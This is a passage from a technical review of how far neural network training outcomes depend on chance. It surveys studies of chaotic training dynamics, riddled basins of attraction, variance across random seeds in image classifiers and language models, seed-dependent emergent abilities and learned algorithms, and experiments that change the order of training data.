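In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) measured the exponent in a network with 83 weights that learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), from the same group, studied a digit classifier with 50,890 weights. Both networks trained on all their data at every step, so one epoch was one step. The experimenters shifted every initial weight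 by up to $10^{-8}$ and tracked the distance between the runs.

| Network | Weights | Learning rate | How nearby runs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris classifier, Danovski and colleagues | 83 | 0.01 | Slowly and irregularly, not exponentially |
| Iris classifier, Danovski and colleagues | 83 | 1 | Exponentially at first, with an exponent of about 0.33 |
| Digit classifier, Jiménez-González and colleagues | 50,890 | Below about 1 | Not exponentially |
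| Digit classifier, Jiménez-González and colleagues | 50,890 | 10 | Exponentially for about 30 steps, with an exponent of about 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues | About 1 million | 0.1 at its peak | Not exponentially |

An exponent of 0.68 means that the distance nearly doubles at every step, so a difference of $10^{-8}$ reaches size one in about 27 steps. The runs are then about as far apart as they can get, and the growth stops. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) recovered the exponent and the time at which the growth stops even after compressing the digit classifier's state at each step into a single number.

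The digit classifier still learned in the chaotic range of learning rates. It reached 90 percent accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where almost every starting point began to show exponential separation. The iris classifier, by contrast, learned very little at a learning rate of 5. The exponent of 0.33 for the iris classifier is a slight overestimate for the average start, because Danovski and colleagues left out the roughly 10 percent of starting points that showed no clear exponential growth.

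In ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. This may be because their training recipe differed in many ways from those of the small networks, including its use of minibatches and a much lower learning rate. Learning rates are hard to compare across networks, though, because the relevant quantity is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. A short exponential phase may also have been missed. At an exponent of 0.68, a perturbation needs only about 10 extra steps to catch up with one a thousand times larger, and that delay would be invisible on a graph of 25,000 steps. The curves for perturbations of different sizes did nearly coincide, which is consistent with such a phase but does not establish that it occurred in ResNet-20.

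The word "chaotic" is justified for the factorization problem, where there are proofs, and for the first few dozen steps of some small networks at high learning rates. For ResNet-20, "sensitive" is the better word, because sensitivity is what Kwok and colleagues demonstrated. Sensitivity shows that changing a single weight can change where training ends, but not that each additional digit of precision lets one predict the run for a fixed number of further steps.

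### Riddled basins

In an ordinary chaotic system, measuring the initial state more precisely lets you predict further ahead. Ly and Gong (2025, revised 2026) propose in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that greater precision may hardly help in neural network training.

Usually, a start well inside a basin of attraction leads to the same solution as all its close neighbors, and the outcome is uncertain only near the edge. In a *riddled* basin, which has no interior, every ball around any start, however small, contains a nonzero fraction of starts that lead somewhere else.

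To measure how much precision helps, let $f(\varepsilon)$ be the probability that two starts no more than $\varepsilon$ apart lead to different outcomes. For small $\varepsilon$ it typically follows a power law,

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the *uncertainty exponent*. With a smooth edge $\phi$ is 1, so specifying the start ten times more precisely makes a wrong prediction ten times less likely. For the fractal edge that Liang and Montúfar found in factorization with a weight penalty, the improvement was a factor of 5.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.75. An exponent of zero would mean that extra precision achieves nothing.

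Ly and Gong show how riddling can arise in a network with one input, two hidden neurons and four weights, which they trained on eight random data points at a learning rate of 2.7. The settings in which the two neurons have identical weights form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. A run that starts in the plane never leaves it, because identical neurons stay identical. The settings in which one neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's form a second such plane.

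At this learning rate, a run in the first plane never settles and moves chaotically, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.12. Runs that start outside the plane may be drawn toward it, because their distance from it shrinks on average, though only slowly, with an exponent of −0.019. The chaotic motion also keeps passing close to points where the distance from the plane grows. The exponent for this distance was positive over 28.9 percent of 32-step stretches and 0.7 percent of 512-step stretches.

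A run that is still slightly outside the plane when it comes near one of these points can escape. It then ends up in the second plane, or its weights grow without limit. Each of these points therefore has a wedge of settings attached to it from which runs escape. Runs also escape from any setting that leads into the wedge after any number of steps, and these settings form wedges of their own. Because the motion is chaotic, these earlier wedges occur next to every part of the region where the run moves, leaving holes throughout the basin.

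Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of these networks at each level of precision and found an uncertainty exponent of 0.08. To halve the probability of a wrong prediction, one would have to specify the starting point about $2^{1/0.08} \approx 5{,}800$ times more precisely.

The model is far from ordinary training. At a learning rate of 1 only parts of the basins are riddled, and at 0.1 the riddling disappears. The difference between the two planes also matters less than it seems, because every network in one plane has a counterpart in the other that computes exactly the same function. The neurons use tanh, and $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so a neuron with input weight −1 and output weight −2 contributes $-2\tanh(-x)$, which equals the $2\tanh(x)$ of a neuron with weights 1 and 2. As in factorization, much of the unpredictability therefore concerns only the weights, not the function the network computes.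 The exception is a run whose weights grow without limit, because that run has failed.

### Half a million networks

Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 larger networks to find out whether they behave like this. In their main example, they trained a 12-layer classifier with 12,036 weights to recognize handwritten digits. During training, the weights of some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to almost nothing, and the researchers treated the set of these "dead" neurons as the outcome. Training from a 255-by-255 grid of starting points produced 1,772 different sets.

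Pairs of nearby starting points led to different sets in 47.7 percent of cases. This figure stayed the same as the distance between the starting points shrank by ten orders of magnitude, down to a change of one bit. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002, even on deterministic hardware.

Dead neurons may not affect what a network does, so Ly and Gong also compared the networks' answers. The effect was much smaller here, with two networks trained from nearby starting points disagreeing on about 2.9 percent of inputs. Moving the starting points closer together did not reduce this figure, so the exponent for the learned function was also zero within the margin of error.

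The researchers had deliberately given half of the training images wrong labels, partly because this makes neurons die out sooner and so shortens the experiment. This could have produced the result artificially, since it encourages the outcome they were counting. They ruled this out by repeating the experiment with correct labels, where the exponent for the weights was again indistinguishable from zero. The networks disagreed on 3.5 percent of inputs, and this barely changed over six orders of magnitude.

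They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At a nearly optimal learning rate, networks trained from nearby starting points disagreed on 27 percent of the reviews. With only two possible labels, one network must be wrong whenever two disagree, so these networks were wrong on at least 13.5 percent of the reviews on average. Some of the disagreement may come from runs that went badly rather than from equally good networks that classify the reviews differently.

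A lower learning rate removed most of the differences. When Ly and Gong reduced it from 0.1 to 0.001 for the digit classifier with correct labels, disagreement fell from 3.5 to about 0.4 percent. For BERT, a very low learning rate reduced disagreement to 0.1 percent. But in most of their experiments, the rates that made training reproducible also made it less successful.

None of this proves that large networks have riddled basins. Ly and Gong checked the conditions for riddling only in the four-weight model, because the calculation is intractable for larger ones. They describe the results for larger networks as "consistent with" riddling, which they call a "candidate" explanation. They measured the main exponents around a single starting point very close to one of the special subspaces, although they report similar results from other points.

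Ordinary sensitivity could also produce an exponent near zero. Suppose a basin has an interior, but nearby runs separate exponentially for a while before they commit to a solution. The basins will then be interwoven down to some smallest scale and solid below it. If differences between runs grow at an exponential rate of only 0.05 per step, 1,000 steps magnify them by a factor of about $10^{21}$. The solid parts would be far smaller than the gaps between the numbers a computer can store, and an experimenter would see the same flat line as in a riddled basin. The main experiment ran for about 14,000 steps, so this possibility is hard to exclude.

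Under either explanation, copying the initial weights to a few more decimal places would not help someone reproduce a network. The explanations differ in what they imply about contingency. In a riddled basin, specifying real-valued initial weights to any finite number of digits would not determine the outcome, so it would be contingent in the unpredictability sense at every level of precision. Even then, a deterministic program that starts from the same stored bits will produce the same network every time.

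### Differences that matter and causes that happen

A perturbation experiment can establish that a small cause changed the result, but not whether the change matters. The one-bit change that Summers and Dinneen made altered about a tenth of the answers and moved the accuracy by 0.12 points. A developer who only wants a good classifier can ignore this, but it might matter to a hospital that replaces one network with another of equal accuracy, if patients with the same scan would now get a different result. Barriers and disagreement rates also don't show whether the mechanism changed. Two networks could disagree on a tenth of the images because they recognize animals by different features, or because they use the same features and weigh borderline cases differently.

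The experiments show the effect of a perturbation but not how likely it is to occur, and that likelihood varies widely. Changes smaller than rounding noise happen all the time on ordinary GPUs, so ResNet-20's sensitivity to a change in a single weight matters to almost anyone who trains it. On deterministic hardware, the same change happens only if somebody makes it. A sudden 10 percent shift in the weights halfway through training would hardly ever happen without an experimenter.

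Finally, one perturbed run cannot reveal how often each outcome occurs. Estimating that takes many complete runs with different seeds.

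## Repeated runs: training the same recipe with new seeds

Experimenters have tested contingency in the sense of unpredictability by repeating the same training recipe with as few as three seeds and as many as 60,000. How much the runs vary depends largely on which outcome they measure.

### Lucky seeds and test-set noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two best published methods have been less than 1 point apart, so the choice of seed could easily determine which looked better.

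A network with a high score may be better at recognizing images in general, or it may just happen to do well on these particular images. To distinguish the two, Jordan split the test images into halves of 5,000. If some seeds produce better networks, runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after 4 epochs of training, but hardly at all after 64. The best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

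The reason is that the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 percent, should get both right, and 21.83 percent did. A network's score is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, where each coin has its own bias. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, and there are $n$ images, the variance of the error rate between runs is

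$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. Jordan uses the small excess to estimate that the networks' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Nearly all the variation in scores is therefore noise from the limited size of the test set.

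Jordan also shows that some of this noise is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and take all the images that 30 percent of the networks call cats. Other researchers had found that about 30 percent of such images really are cats, a property called *class-wise calibration*. In general, if a share $q$ of the networks say "cat" for a group of images, a share $q$ of the images are cats, which $1-q$ of the networks get wrong. The rest are dogs, which $q$ of the networks get wrong. The average error rate in the group is thus $2q(1-q)$. The variance that each image contributes is $q(1-q)$, exactly half of that. Averaging over all the images, and ignoring the small real differences between networks, gives

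$$\text{variance of the score} \approx \frac{\text{average error rate}}{2n}$$

For an error rate of 4 percent on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and its predictions matched the measured spread almost perfectly. We can therefore predict how widely scores will spread from the average error rate, even though we can't predict which seed will score highest.

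Bethard counts trying several seeds and keeping the best network as a safe use of random seeds. With Jordan's classifier, the network chosen this way would do no better than average on new images. The method does help in some other cases, where networks trained with different seeds differ in true accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on new photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Real differences also grew when Jordan set the learning rate too high.

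*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports another exception. The variation between fine-tuning runs of a language model with different seeds was about twice the sampling error usually quoted for a test of that size. Independent errors of the kind Jordan found cannot produce more variation than the sampling error, so these runs probably differed in real quality.

Even when the true accuracy is nearly the same for every seed, the networks differ in their answers on many individual images. For example, we can't reliably predict from the recipe whether a given run will recognize the image that 36.2 percent of Jordan's networks got right.

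### Language models trained from scratch

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did a similar experiment with language models. They took the five smallest models of the Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million weights, and added nine new runs to the existing one for each size. Every seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

Scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. Those two were among the runs with the largest models, and in both the training loss suddenly shot up. The researchers summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five stages. The stable runs all passed through the stages in the same order, while the two outliers left one stage too early and later fell back to an earlier one.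 Their weights started to look abnormal long before their scores dropped. But the stages reliably predicted the final score only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The models agreed much less on individual answers. To measure agreement, van der Wal and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

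At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this means two models would give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Around step 1,000, when the models were just beginning to do better than guessing, $\kappa$ was higher, at about 0.7. The researchers suspect that the models all started out preferring the same wrong answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five runs of each size and compared the probabilities $p$ and $p'$ that two models gave to each possible next token $s$. Their measure of difference was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

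$$\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they started using the context and became less alike, even though they were all getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones never did. The models came to agree closely on common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were less alike at the end of training than before it began.

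Studies of models with more than a billion weights have used fewer seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over a set of tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights, with three seeds per model.

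Runs differ more on single tests than in averages over many tests. On a grammar test, the same three 3-billion-weight runs differed by 1.6 points, and the benefit of the method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model in which accuracy varied greatly on many tests but was fairly stable on a common test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

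### Inputs unlike the training data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) gave early evidence, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, that networks with similar scores can differ greatly. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained network, so the seed changed only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer. On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

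The researchers then used HANS, a test that detects when networks rely on shortcuts such as shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs. The standard test seldom includes such pairs, so a network that relied on shared words could score as well on it as one that didn't. Similarly, the two-weight regression model gave the same output for every seed on the training input, but its outputs differed on a new one.

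Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar pattern in pretraining. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each identified by a code. They then pretrained 278 small language models with different seeds on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never showed the models the cities' coordinates. The final losses all lay within a 5 percent band.

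They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of the same kind, median accuracy was 89 percent. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 62 of the 278 models clearly did better on these than models that had never learned how the two groups of cities relate.

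Pretraining loss did little to predict which models would perform best after fine-tuning. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the top 15. The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance. The recipe therefore nearly determined a model's pretraining loss, but not how well it would respond to later training.

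### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

In the experiments above, most results varied around a single typical value. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied tasks where the results form two clusters. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks solved most of the 40-digit problems and others solved almost none, with few in between.

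Such clusters can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose successful networks score 95 percent and unsuccessful ones 5 percent, and that increasing network size raises the share of successful runs from 40 to 60 percent. The average score rises from 41 to 59 percent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 95. A researcher who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump somewhere, and another researcher with different seeds may see it at a different size. In the addition experiment, the average score and the share of successful runs both rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common score jumped.

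Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. A network that gets each digit right with probability 0.9 gets all 40 digits right only 1.5 percent of the time, but at 0.99 per digit it succeeds 67 percent of the time, so a smooth improvement on single digits can look like a sudden new ability. Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring the networks' loss, which changes smoothly, and found that the losses still formed two clusters.

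One truly abrupt change in their experiments was the appearance of the successful cluster once networks had three layers. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. A network apparently needs some minimum size to learn the skill. That minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one network at each size would probably overestimate it.

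Zhao and colleagues also worked with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Pretraining them dozens of times would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 5 percent of the data were questions, most of the models with half a billion weights failed to answer in the right format. At 10 percent these models split into two clusters, and above 20 percent they all did about as well as guessing or better. The models with 1.5 billion weights already reached that level at 10 percent.

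In a third experiment, the seed determined which of two rules a network learned. The networks turned statements into questions, and the training examples did not show which rule was correct. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A network might instead move whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Most six-layer networks followed the English rule on every test sentence, but some always followed the other rule. With more training sentences that favored the English rule, more networks learned it, but not all. This is a real case like the divisibility example, in which 60 percent of seeds led to solution S.

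The outcome of one run is unpredictable in these experiments, but its probability can be measured reproducibly. If half of 200 runs succeed, the recipe's true success rate is probably within about 7 percentage points of 50%, and another laboratory using its own seeds should get a similar figure. This rate describes the recipe as a whole and is of little help in predicting the result of a particular seed.

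Changing the recipe can widen or narrow the range of results. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on several tasks, with 40 seeds per task, and sorted the checkpoints into stages. Van der Wal and colleagues later applied the same method to language models. On an arithmetic task, the runs took several different routes, and some learned to generalize thousands of epochs before others. On CIFAR-100, all 40 runs took the same route. This difference came from the recipes. Image classifiers also took different routes when the researchers removed two common stabilizing features, and adding such features to the arithmetic networks made them less sensitive to the seed.

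### Initial weights or data order

A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Research on which matters more has produced conflicting results. Jordan cites two studies in which the initial weights had the larger effect on image classifiers' predictions, and another in which data order had the larger effect on performance.

When training is very sensitive, it may not be possible to say how much of the variation between runs comes from each source. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing either source alone produced about as much disagreement as changing a single weight. Each source therefore seems to account for all of the variation by itself, and the shares do not add up to 100 percent.

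Experiments on larger language models also find that both initial weights and data order matter. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of ten models with a billion weights each, varying only the initial weights in one set and only the data order in the other. Tests whose scores varied more within either set also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run. On one science test, scores differed by as much as 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-weight model. Some of the apparent difference between two seeds may therefore depend on when each run stopped.

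*Physics of Language Models* reports that scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined Pythia models in which data order and initial weights were varied separately. It tentatively suggests that data order may have caused somewhat more variation than the initial weights in how much different kinds of text contributed to learning over time.

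Yang and Park did the most thorough crossing. They took ten of their seeds and combined the initial weights from each with the data order from every other, which meant pretraining 90 more models. The best seed's success did not come from its initial weights alone. With the other data orders, those weights averaged only 15 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, and the seed's data order averaged 18 percent with other weights. Over all ten seeds, the original score barely predicted how well a seed's weights or data order would do in new combinations. The best new combination reached 36 percent, although the two seeds it came from had scored only 30 and 25.

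Yang and Park conclude that success depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. It could also be that any change at all produces a new random result, so that a good combination is just luck. They trained only one model per combination, so they can't rule out either explanation. Repeating the successful runs with a single initial weight slightly altered could distinguish the two. If the scores fell as often as they did after a complete change of data order, there would be nothing special about the successful combinations.

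### The clock and the pizza

Runs can also reach the same answers by different mechanisms. The best-known example is *modular addition*, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas analyzed trained networks and found two ways of performing modular addition.

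Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network stores a position as a cosine and a sine, so it has to multiply these values to add two angles, as in $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.

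The *pizza* algorithm uses the midpoint between the two positions instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies toward 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, toward 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 or 14 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock. Pairs that add up to 3 or 15 have midpoints on the line through half past one and half past seven. Twelve such lines, one for each answer, cut the clock face like a pizza. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, not which side of the center it is on.

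This avoids multiplying the two inputs but has a weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, which lies on every line and reveals nothing about the answer. If $w$ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the support that the two algorithms give to a possible answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

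The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for 10 and 4. Real networks avoid the problem by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Researchers can also use the factor to identify the algorithm, because a pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the inputs and a clock network's does not.

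Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the settings or the initial weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm, and that some networks ran both algorithms at once. But their clearest examples came from changing the architecture. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, and one with attention fixed in advance learned the pizza algorithm. Much of the contrast is therefore between recipes, which makes it weaker evidence that a single recipe can produce different algorithms.

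Later researchers have questioned whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 3 together determine its remainder on division by 6. In one pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, some neurons respond to every fourth number or so, which gives a rough remainder on division by 4. The network combines several such rough remainders to identify the answer, as clock networks do. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares networks of one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds for each, and argues that they may begin with different geometric arrangements of the inputs but tend to finish with the same one.

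Whether the mechanism is contingent therefore depends on how much detail we include in its description, as it did for the color vision of primates and marsupials. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds a clock-like method in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, but we cannot tell from one model whether another seed would have led to the same method.

### Whether internal features recur

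In most tasks nobody knows the possible algorithms in advance, so researchers compare internal features. Several studies have found that these recur from seed to seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 million weights from four seeds. The model had 16 attention heads, units that each relate words to one another in their own way. For many pieces of text, the researchers measured how strongly each head supported or opposed the next token, then drew a map that placed texts with similar results close together. The same kinds of text, such as repeated phrases, word endings and runs of spaces, tended to appear in the same parts of the map for every seed. The maps also developed similarly during training, though with some differences.

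Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and names from the activations of their Pythia models. The classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses a coarser measure, the CKA between pairs of layers within each model, and finds nearly the same pattern of similarities across three seeds.

Yang and Park's models show much less recurrence. Their reconstructed internal maps of the cities looked markedly different from seed to seed. The differences appeared early in pretraining and lasted until the end.

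They also showed that the internal map affects what a model can learn later. In a separate version of the experiment, they gave models the true coordinates of the cities throughout training, and accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17 to 90 percent. Coordinates assigned to the wrong cities had no effect. They then trained two poor models to match the activations of a good one, which raised their accuracy from below 10 percent to 28 and 27 percent. Training the poor models to imitate the good one's outputs did not help. The good and poor models already agreed on 81 percent of next tokens, so their outputs showed little of the internal difference.

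Some of the positive and negative findings concern the same networks. Yang and Park also fine-tuned the ten Pythia models with 160 million weights on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked them which country a person lived in, which requires combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across these models, among which van der Wal and colleagues had found no outliers. It ranged from 30 to 54 percent across the 410-million-weight models, though the two outlier runs may account for part of that spread. Networks can evidently contain the same kinds of information but organize it differently enough to affect later learning.

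### Few seeds and small models

Three runs can give a reasonable estimate of the average but a poor one of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one measured from three runs. The standard deviation of 0.56 points in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.5 points. Three runs are also likely to miss a second cluster of results. If 20 percent of seeds lead to a different solution, all three runs will miss it 51 percent of the time. Estimates remain uncertain even with ten runs. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models were outliers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

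It is also unclear whether larger networks depend less on the seed. The larger Pythia models converged more, and the larger Qwen models handled multiple-choice questions more consistently. But the larger version of BERT varied far more than the smaller one when fine-tuned, and both PolyPythias outliers were models of the largest size. In the question experiment, the three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70 percent accuracy. The six-layer networks were large enough to follow a rule consistently, but they did not all follow the same one. A larger network may learn one skill reliably while its seed still determines how it learns another.

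Repeating the pretraining of a very large model would be extremely expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, but its intermediate checkpoints were not public. Zhao and colleagues used a much cheaper method, re-randomizing the last layers in 80 copies of Qwen. However, the copies share everything the earlier layers learned in a single pretraining run, so this method cannot detect differences that another seed would have produced in those layers.

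## Order experiments: the same training material in a different sequence

Repeating a recipe with new seeds shows how often each outcome occurs, but not whether an early stage of training made some outcomes more likely. To test for this kind of path dependence, researchers train networks on the same material in different orders.

### The ideal experiment

For each of many seeds, an experimenter would create two networks with the same starting weights. One would train on material A and then B, the other on B and then A, so that both see each example the same number of times. Both would then go through the same final phase C, with the same batches in the same order. The experimenter would compare the outcomes of all the A-B-C networks with those of all the B-A-C networks.

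A network that trains on B after A usually loses much of what it learned from A, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Without Phase C, this forgetting would dominate the comparison. Phase C must continue until the outcome stops changing, or a temporary difference will look permanent.

The number of seeds needed depends on the outcome being measured. If half of all networks learn a certain solution whatever the order, two groups of 20 networks trained in different orders can still differ by 30 percentage points by chance. Accuracy usually varies much less between seeds, so five networks per order may be enough to detect a difference of several points.

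The experimenter also needs pairs that train in the *same* order, with a tiny change to one network's starting weights. These pairs show how far apart two networks end up when the order isn't reversed.

### Digits in two orders

A recent experiment comes close to this design. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits. One network in each pair trained for ten epochs on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9. The other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches. Mutlu cleared the optimizer's buffers before this final phase, so only the weights could carry anything over from the earlier phases.

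Mutlu compared the networks' internal representations by calculating the CKA between them at two layers and subtracting the average from 1. The result, called the history score, is zero for a perfect match. A pair counted as matched in behavior once both networks classified at least 97 percent of the test images correctly and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 updates. When they met it, their history scores averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3.1 percent of predictions. After 10,000 updates, the two networks' accuracies averaged 98.60 and 98.48 percent over all 20 pairs, and they disagreed on 2.74 percent of predictions. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, 2.74 percent is close to the maximum of about 2.9 percent that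 these accuracies allow.

Mutlu trained five pairs for 50,000 updates in the final phase, more than ten times as many updates as in the two early phases combined. The history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. The score showed no decline, but five pairs are too few to establish that it grows.

In the main experiment, the two early phases differed in both labels and images. Mutlu therefore ran a version with all ten labels in both phases, where A contained upright digits and B contained digits turned by 90 degrees. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their history scores at that point averaged 0.162, so the difference does not require separate sets of labels.

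Another control tested whether inactive neurons preserve the effect of early training. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero and receive no gradient whenever their input is negative. If early training leaves such a neuron inactive on every image, later training may be unable to reactivate it. LeakyReLU neurons let 1 percent of a negative input through, so they always receive some gradient. After 50,000 updates, the score was 0.115 for LeakyReLU networks and 0.155 for ReLU networks trained at the same learning rate. Disagreement was also lower, at 1.44 percent compared with 2.56 percent. The score fell in all five pairs, but with so few pairs the standard tests don't rule out chance (p = 0.097 and 0.063).

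### The missing baseline

Mutlu's results show that the final networks causally depended on the order of the early phases, but they don't show that the order changed the probabilities of different outcomes. Mutlu reports no pairs of networks trained in the same order from slightly different starting weights, so sensitivity to small changes could by itself have produced the history score of 0.139.

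Once two networks have reached different solutions, further training on the same data may leave them there regardless of what first separated them, so the persistence of the difference does not show what caused it.

Results from other digit classifiers vary too much to substitute for the missing baseline. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30 percent of MNIST images, while Ly and Gong found 3.5 percent for networks with nearly identical starts. So Mutlu's figure of about 3 percent could be ten times the baseline or slightly below it.

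The obvious control would be to train A-B-C twice from almost identical weights. If these pairs also had a history score of about 0.14, reversing the order would have had no more effect than a tiny change to the initial weights. A score of 0.02 would mean that the reversal had more effect. But this still might not show path dependence, because a tiny change may produce less variation between runs than new initial weights do, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's MNIST experiment.

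Comparing networks from different seeds would avoid this problem, and Mutlu's 40 networks would be enough. They form 190 such pairs in which both networks had the order A-B-C, 190 in which both had B-A-C, and 380 with opposite orders. If the order shifts the typical representation, the opposite-order pairs should have a higher average history score than the same-order pairs. If the order does not affect the distribution, the averages should be about equal.

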